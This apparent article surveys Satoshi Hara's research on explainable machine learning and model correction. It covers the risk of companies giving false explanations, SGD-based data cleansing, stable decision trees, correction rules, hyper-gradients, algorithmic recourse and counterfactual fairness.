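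According to Hara's JST report, which describes the 2021 result in general terms, false explanations remained somewhat effective for other cases and other models, which suggests that they are versatile and extremely hard to detect. An auditor therefore can't count on a false explanation to stop working when the company applies it to new people or updates its model.

An explanation from an interested party is therefore weak evidence by itself. Suppose 95% of fair banks would give a reassuring explanation, and 90% of unfair banks could and would do the same. Receiving one then multiplies the odds that the bank is fair by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. The real figures are unknown, because these papers show that companies could mislead people this way but don't measure how often they do. Companies do have motives, and *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) lists avoiding blame and turning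 away unwanted applicants among them. Arai's research unit at the institute RIKEN still listed the risk of falsified explanations among the problems of explainable AI in its summary for the 2025 fiscal year.

One reply is that explanations remain useful to people who have independent access to the model. An engineer debugging her own model has no reason to deceive herself. An auditor who can run the model on cases she chooses can test the company's explanation. If the bank says it refused an applicant for having been in their current job only a short time, she can change only that entry and see whether the decision changes.

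This is a good reply, but it doesn't help applicants, who can't run the bank's model. Checking a similarity-based explanation also requires the training data and, for gradient measures, the model's parameters, which companies often keep private. Even with full access, an explanation given in good faith can be wrong, so the engineer and the auditor still need tests like those of Hanawa and colleagues.

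In his 2025 review in the journal of the Japanese Society of Applied Statistics, Hara wrote that explanation methods "may not always be reliable".

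## Can users correct a model once they see what is wrong?

Users can correct some faults in some kinds of model, but no general method exists. Hara worked on the problem from December 2020 to March 2024 in his PRESTO project, "Communication between machine learning models and users". In his final report to JST, he described explanation as communication from the model to the user, and correction as communication from the user to the model. He expected people to trust a model more if they could change it as well as question it.

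Suppose a loan officer learns that her bank's model penalizes applicants for a short time in their current job far more than she thinks is reasonable. She could find the past loans that led the model to do this, delete them from the training data and retrain the model. She could also retrain it with different settings, or leave it alone and adjust its output for the people affected. Hara and his co-authors worked on all three options.

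### Finding the harmful examples

Before the project began, Hara, Nitanda and Maehara had looked for training examples whose removal would make a model more accurate (*Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, 2019). The direct way is to leave out each example in turn, retrain the model and compare, but a dataset of 50,000 images would need 50,000 rounds of training. The influence function avoids retraining, but it relies on the assumptions that the error is convex and that training has found the best possible parameters, and neural networks usually meet neither condition.

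They based their method on stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which trains a model in many small steps. Each step takes a small batch of examples, computes their loss gradients and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction to reduce the error:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t\,\bar g_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ contains the parameters at step $t$, $\eta_t$ is the step size and $\bar g_t$ is the batch's average loss gradient. If training skips example $j$ at step $s$, the parameters end up slightly different after that step, and later steps shrink or enlarge the gap. For an example used once, the gap at the end of training is approximately

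$$\theta'_T-\theta_T\approx\frac{\eta_s}{b}\,Z_{T-1}Z_{T-2}\cdots Z_{s+1}\,g_j,\qquad Z_t=I-\eta_tH_t$$

where $\theta'_T$ and $\theta_T$ are the final parameters without and with the example, $b$ is the number of examples in a batch, and $g_j$ is the example's loss gradient at step $s$. $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_t$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the batch's gradient changes as the parameters change. If training uses an example several times, the method adds up the contributions.

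Take a model with a single parameter $\theta$, a loss of $(\theta-z)^2/2$, a step size of 0.1 and one example per batch. If the gradient at some step is 2, that step lowers $\theta$ by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so skipping it leaves $\theta$ 0.2 higher. The Hessian of this loss is 1, so each later step multiplies the gap by 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. After ten more steps the gap is

$$0.2\times0.9^{10}\approx0.07$$

Later examples have therefore overwritten about two thirds of the effect. The formula is exact here because the Hessian is constant, but it is only an approximation for a neural network, whose Hessian changes.

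To apply the formula to every example at once, the method retraces the training:

1. During training, save the batch, the step size and the parameters at every step.
2. Afterwards, choose a quantity of interest, such as the average error on held-out data, and compute its gradient.
3. Go back through the saved steps from last to first. At each one, use the current gradient to estimate the effect of each example in the batch, then adjust the gradient to account for that step.

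One backward pass gives an estimate for every training example. The loan officer could choose a refused applicant's score as the quantity of interest, and the method would identify the past loans that lowered it most.

Hara and colleagues first checked the estimates on sets of 200 examples, small enough that they could retrain the model without each example in turn. With logistic regression, the estimated ranking of the examples correlated at 0.93 to 0.95 with the true one, where 1 means the same order. With small neural networks, the correlation was 0.75 on census data, but only 0.45 on newsgroup posts and on handwritten digits. On the posts, the method found roughly eight of the 20 most influential examples. The influence function found about four, and its rankings were less accurate in every test.

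They then trained larger networks on 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and 40,000 photographs from CIFAR10. They removed the images that the method rated most harmful, retrained the networks and measured the error on separate test images. With 100 images removed, the error fell in 25 of 30 runs on MNIST and in 26 of 30 on CIFAR10. Retracing only the last of the 20 passes over the data worked about as well as retracing all of them and needs much less storage.

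Removing outliers, a common way to clean data, did not significantly improve the models. One outlier detector tended to pick images with noisy or vivid backgrounds, while the new method picked images with confusing shapes or backgrounds. A person checking the data by eye would probably have removed the wrong images.

These results support the method as a way to raise overall accuracy. They are weaker evidence that it helps users, because the program deleted the images automatically. Hara and colleagues intended non-experts to inspect each suggested image and decide whether to remove it, but no such people took part. Raising average accuracy also differs from resolving a particular complaint, since the records of past loans behind the loan officer's objection may be accurate.

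*Data Cleansing for GANs* (Terashita, Ohashi and Hara, 2025) extended the approach to generative adversarial networks, in which a generator makes images and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Only the discriminator receives the training images, so removing one affects the generator indirectly. The new method tracks how a change in one network's parameters alters the other's gradient. It measures harm by image quality instead of training loss, because the loss depends on how good the discriminator is. Removing the images it identified as harmful improved several measures of image quality.

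In the PRESTO project too, Hara had planned to correct models through training examples. This proved harder than he expected, and from about the middle of the project he tried other approaches.

### Keeping the rest of the model the same

Retraining can change much more than the user wants. Hara noted in his 2022 annual report that if training is unstable, the new model may be entirely different from the old one and lose the old one's good properties too. The loan officer might delete three misleading records and get a decision tree that uses different criteria from the old tree for every applicant.

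Hara and Yoshida (2023), in *Average Sensitivity of Decision Tree Learning*, measured this instability. For a learning algorithm $A$ and a dataset $L$ with $n$ examples, average sensitivity is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}d\big(A(L),A(L^{(i)})\big)$$

where $L^{(i)}$ is the dataset without example $i$. To find the distance $d$ between two trees, start at the top, remove the part they have in common, and count the remaining questions and answers in both. Suppose each tree has one question and two possible answers. If only one answer differs, the distance is 2, but if the questions differ, it is 6. Two trees can make identical predictions and still be far apart. Hara and Yoshida chose this measure because a reader cannot easily see that trees with different structures are equivalent.

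The usual algorithm builds a decision tree greedily, choosing the question with the highest score at each point. If two questions classify 90 and 89 examples correctly, the algorithm chooses the first. If someone then deletes a few examples and the scores become 85 and 86, it chooses the second, and everything below that question in the tree can change. Near-ties like this are common because a dataset often has many almost equally good models, as Hara's work on listing models showed.

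Hara and Yoshida's algorithm chooses the question at random, giving better questions a higher chance:

$$P(\omega)\propto\exp\!\left(\frac{2\log|\Omega|}{\varepsilon\,m}\,s(\omega)\right)$$

Here $s(\omega)$ is the score of question $\omega$, $m$ is the best available score, $|\Omega|$ is the number of possible questions, and $\varepsilon$ sets how far the algorithm may depart from the best question. With only the two questions above and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the first has a 54% chance of being chosen before the deletion and 46% after it.

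The algorithm reuses the same random numbers when it retrains, because new ones could change the tree even if the data stayed the same. In the example, the choice of question then changes in only about 8% of cases, whereas the greedy algorithm always switches.

Hara and Yoshida proved that average sensitivity falls as the dataset grows or as $\varepsilon$ rises, but a higher $\varepsilon$ weakens the guarantee of accuracy on the training data. The strongest version of their result requires the score of the best complete tree below each question, which is NP-hard to compute. The practical version scores each question as if it were the last, as greedy algorithms do, and has a weaker guarantee.

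In one test, they trained a tree on 436 breast cancer cases, then retrained it 100 times with a random 10% of the cases missing. With $\varepsilon=0.3$, their algorithm reproduced the original tree 72 times, while the greedy algorithm reproduced its own 10 times. When their algorithm produced a different tree, the most common alternatives mostly differed from the original in small parts. The greedy algorithm's second most common tree was drastically different from its original.

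On the two small datasets, sensitivity and accuracy on the training data began to fall only when $\varepsilon$ exceeded about 0.1. On the larger datasets, accuracy on new data fell only slightly. On one of these, which needed deep trees, the greedy trees tended to be less stable and less accurate. Hara and Yoshida suspected overfitting, because few examples reach the bottom of a deep tree and the greedy algorithm may choose a question there by chance.

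Stability is useful only alongside accuracy, since an algorithm that ignored its data and always returned the same tree would have an average sensitivity of zero. Average sensitivity also concerns random deletions, whereas someone correcting a model chooses which examples to delete. A stable algorithm makes unrelated parts of the tree less likely to change, but it doesn't ensure that the part the loan officer dislikes will change, and it might even make that part harder to change.

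### Patching a model with readable rules

A company can avoid retraining a model by keeping the old one and correcting its output. In *Explainable and Local Correction of Classification Models Using Decision Trees* (2022), Hara and a group from Fujitsu led by Hirofumi Suzuki compared this to a software update, where users expect release notes and few changes. Their method doesn't need the old training data, which a company may have had to delete for privacy reasons.

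The method trains a small decision tree on new examples. Each leaf of the tree contains an amount to add to the old model's score. In their illustration, the tree adds 0.2 for people under 20, subtracts 0.3 for people aged 30 to 39, and leaves everyone else's score alone. Training minimises

$$\sum_i\Big(-\log p_i+\lambda\,\|T(x_i)\|_2\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the corrected model gives to the right answer for example $i$, and $T(x_i)$ is the correction. The second term penalises the size of the correction and sets many corrections to exactly zero. A larger $\lambda$ means fewer people affected.

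In one test, Suzuki and colleagues corrected a network that had learned to classify skin lesions from photographs alone. They used a clinical checklist that had since become available. The correction tree changed about 15% of the predictions and had the best ratio of right to wrong changes, while the alternatives changed more than 25%. For lesions that had a high checklist score and were hard to diagnose, one of its rules favoured an ordinary mole if the doctor could feel that the lesion was raised, and melanoma otherwise. A dermatologist can dispute that rule, which she couldn't do if the change were spread across millions of network weights.

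The results were more mixed on census data, where the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The correction tree was the most accurate method, but it missed more high earners than any other method. A random forest that used the old model's scores also changed fewer predictions than the tree did.

A tree contains only a few rules, and they can't overlap. Suzuki, Iwashita and colleagues (2023), in *Rule Mining for Correcting Classification Models*, therefore listed every short rule that corrects enough errors and is reliable enough. They measured a rule's reliability by its confidence:

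$$\text{confidence}=\frac{\text{wrong predictions put right}}{\text{wrong predictions put right}+\text{right predictions made wrong}}$$

If a rule changes 20 predictions and improves 18 of them, its confidence is 0.9, the minimum they required. Their algorithm usually found over 100 times as many rules as the other methods. To test whether the extra rules were useful, they altered the data in ten known regions and checked how well each method identified them. The full list did best in every case, but it was too long to check. When they grouped similar rules and kept up to 100 representatives, the shorter list still beat the correction tree in almost all cases, but keeping up to 20 was not enough.

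Suzuki and colleagues also used the rules to decide what further data to collect, which raised accuracy on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, which covered loan customers, collecting data at random worked better, probably because the model's mistakes were scattered throughout the data.

In both papers, the evidence that a prediction is wrong comes from new examples with known outcomes. The loan officer's objection is harder to handle if she thinks the model is unfair even when it predicts repayment accurately. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), a survey by other researchers, describes a system that applied users' edits to a model's rules without retraining it. According to the survey, this worked as a "band-aid", but results deteriorated when the behaviour users wanted differed too much from the underlying model.

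### Tuning the settings

Hara's other approach in the PRESTO project was to adjust the training settings, known as hyperparameters. One example is the strength of a penalty on large weights. The user first expresses what she wants as a quantity to minimise, such as the error on applicants who recently changed jobs. The task is then to solve

$$\min_{\lambda}\,f\big(x(\lambda),\lambda\big)\quad\text{where}\quad x(\lambda)=\arg\min_x\,g(x,\lambda)$$

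Here $\lambda$ contains the settings, $g$ is the training error, $x(\lambda)$ is the model those settings produce, and $f$ is what the user wants to reduce. The gradient of $f$ with respect to $\lambda$, called the hyper-gradient, shows how to change the settings.

In *Decentralized Hyper-Gradient Computation over Time-Varying Directed Networks*, Terashita and Hara (2022) computed this gradient for a model that many organisations or devices train together without pooling their data. Earlier methods without a central server had participants exchange Hessian matrices, and a full Hessian for a model with a million parameters has a trillion entries. With Terashita and Hara's method, participants training a model of that size exchange only lists of a million numbers. The method still works if the connections between participants run one way and keep changing.

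They tested it with 100 simulated participants classifying handwritten characters. Each participant adjusted the shared model to its own data. When connections between participants were one-way and changed over time, average accuracy was 85.6%, compared with 80.1% for a single shared model and 73.4% when participants trained alone. Accuracy also improved for participants who had unusually low accuracy. The proof that the estimated gradient is close to the true one assumes a strongly convex training error, which rules out neural networks like the ones in this test.

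The same calculation can also find harmful training examples. If the settings are the weights given to individual examples, the hyper-gradient estimates the effect of a participant removing one example. However, the method helps only if users can express what they want as a formula, and a loan officer who disagrees with a model's reason may not be able to do that.

### Two judgements of the project

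In his final report, Hara was satisfied with the work on explanation but wrote that he had not established a general method of correction. Each technique could be used only for a particular kind of model or problem. When he changed models to bring them closer to what a user wanted, they often performed worse or behaved very differently from the original. He did not know whether these side effects could be avoided in principle. He thought a practical method might take several to about ten years of steady research. One possible lead was unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model.

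JST's evaluation was much more favourable. The evaluators called the research extremely original, expected it to have a very large academic and industrial impact, and praised it for combining several fields. They described the results as technology that achieves two-way communication between models and users, and did not mention that the original plan had failed.

Both judgements can be fair, since much of the evaluators' praise was for the idea and its promise. But Hara's account is the better guide to what a user can do now, because he had tried the methods and reported results that reflected badly on his own plan. His forecast is less certain, because it depends on a problem he thought might have no solution.

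### Advice, fairness and current projects

Hara has also worked on algorithmic recourse, which is advice on what a person could change to get a better decision from a model. For example, a refused applicant might be advised to reapply after another year in the same job. In 2025 he published *Algorithmic Recourse for Long-Term Improvement* with Kentaro Kanamori, Ken Kobayashi and Takuya Takagi at the machine learning conference ICML. Other researchers cited it the same year in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*.

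Long-term improvement is harder to achieve than a changed prediction. If the advice gets the applicant accepted but makes her no more likely to repay, she may end up with a debt she can't afford. Recourse also leaves the model unchanged, so if the model is at fault, the applicant has to spend a year making up for the bank's mistake.

Another of his 2025 papers is about path-specific counterfactual fairness. Under this standard, a decision is fair if the person would have received the same one had a sensitive attribute, such as her sex, been different, counting only the routes of influence that people consider unfair. An earlier method, in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018), corrects the inputs that the attribute affects through unfair routes and keeps the remaining information. People still have to choose which routes are unfair, and they may disagree. A bank, for example, might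 allow sex to affect its decisions through income but not through career breaks.

Hara's University of Electro-Communications profile lists two current grants that are also relevant to correcting models. One funds his research on active evaluation, which began in April 2023 and could make it easier to check whether a correction has damaged the rest of a model. The other funds Yoshida's project on less sensitive algorithms, which runs to March 2029. Hara and Yoshida's 2023 paper suggested measuring sensitivity by the number of predictions that change, which would extend the idea from single decision trees to random forests and neural networks.
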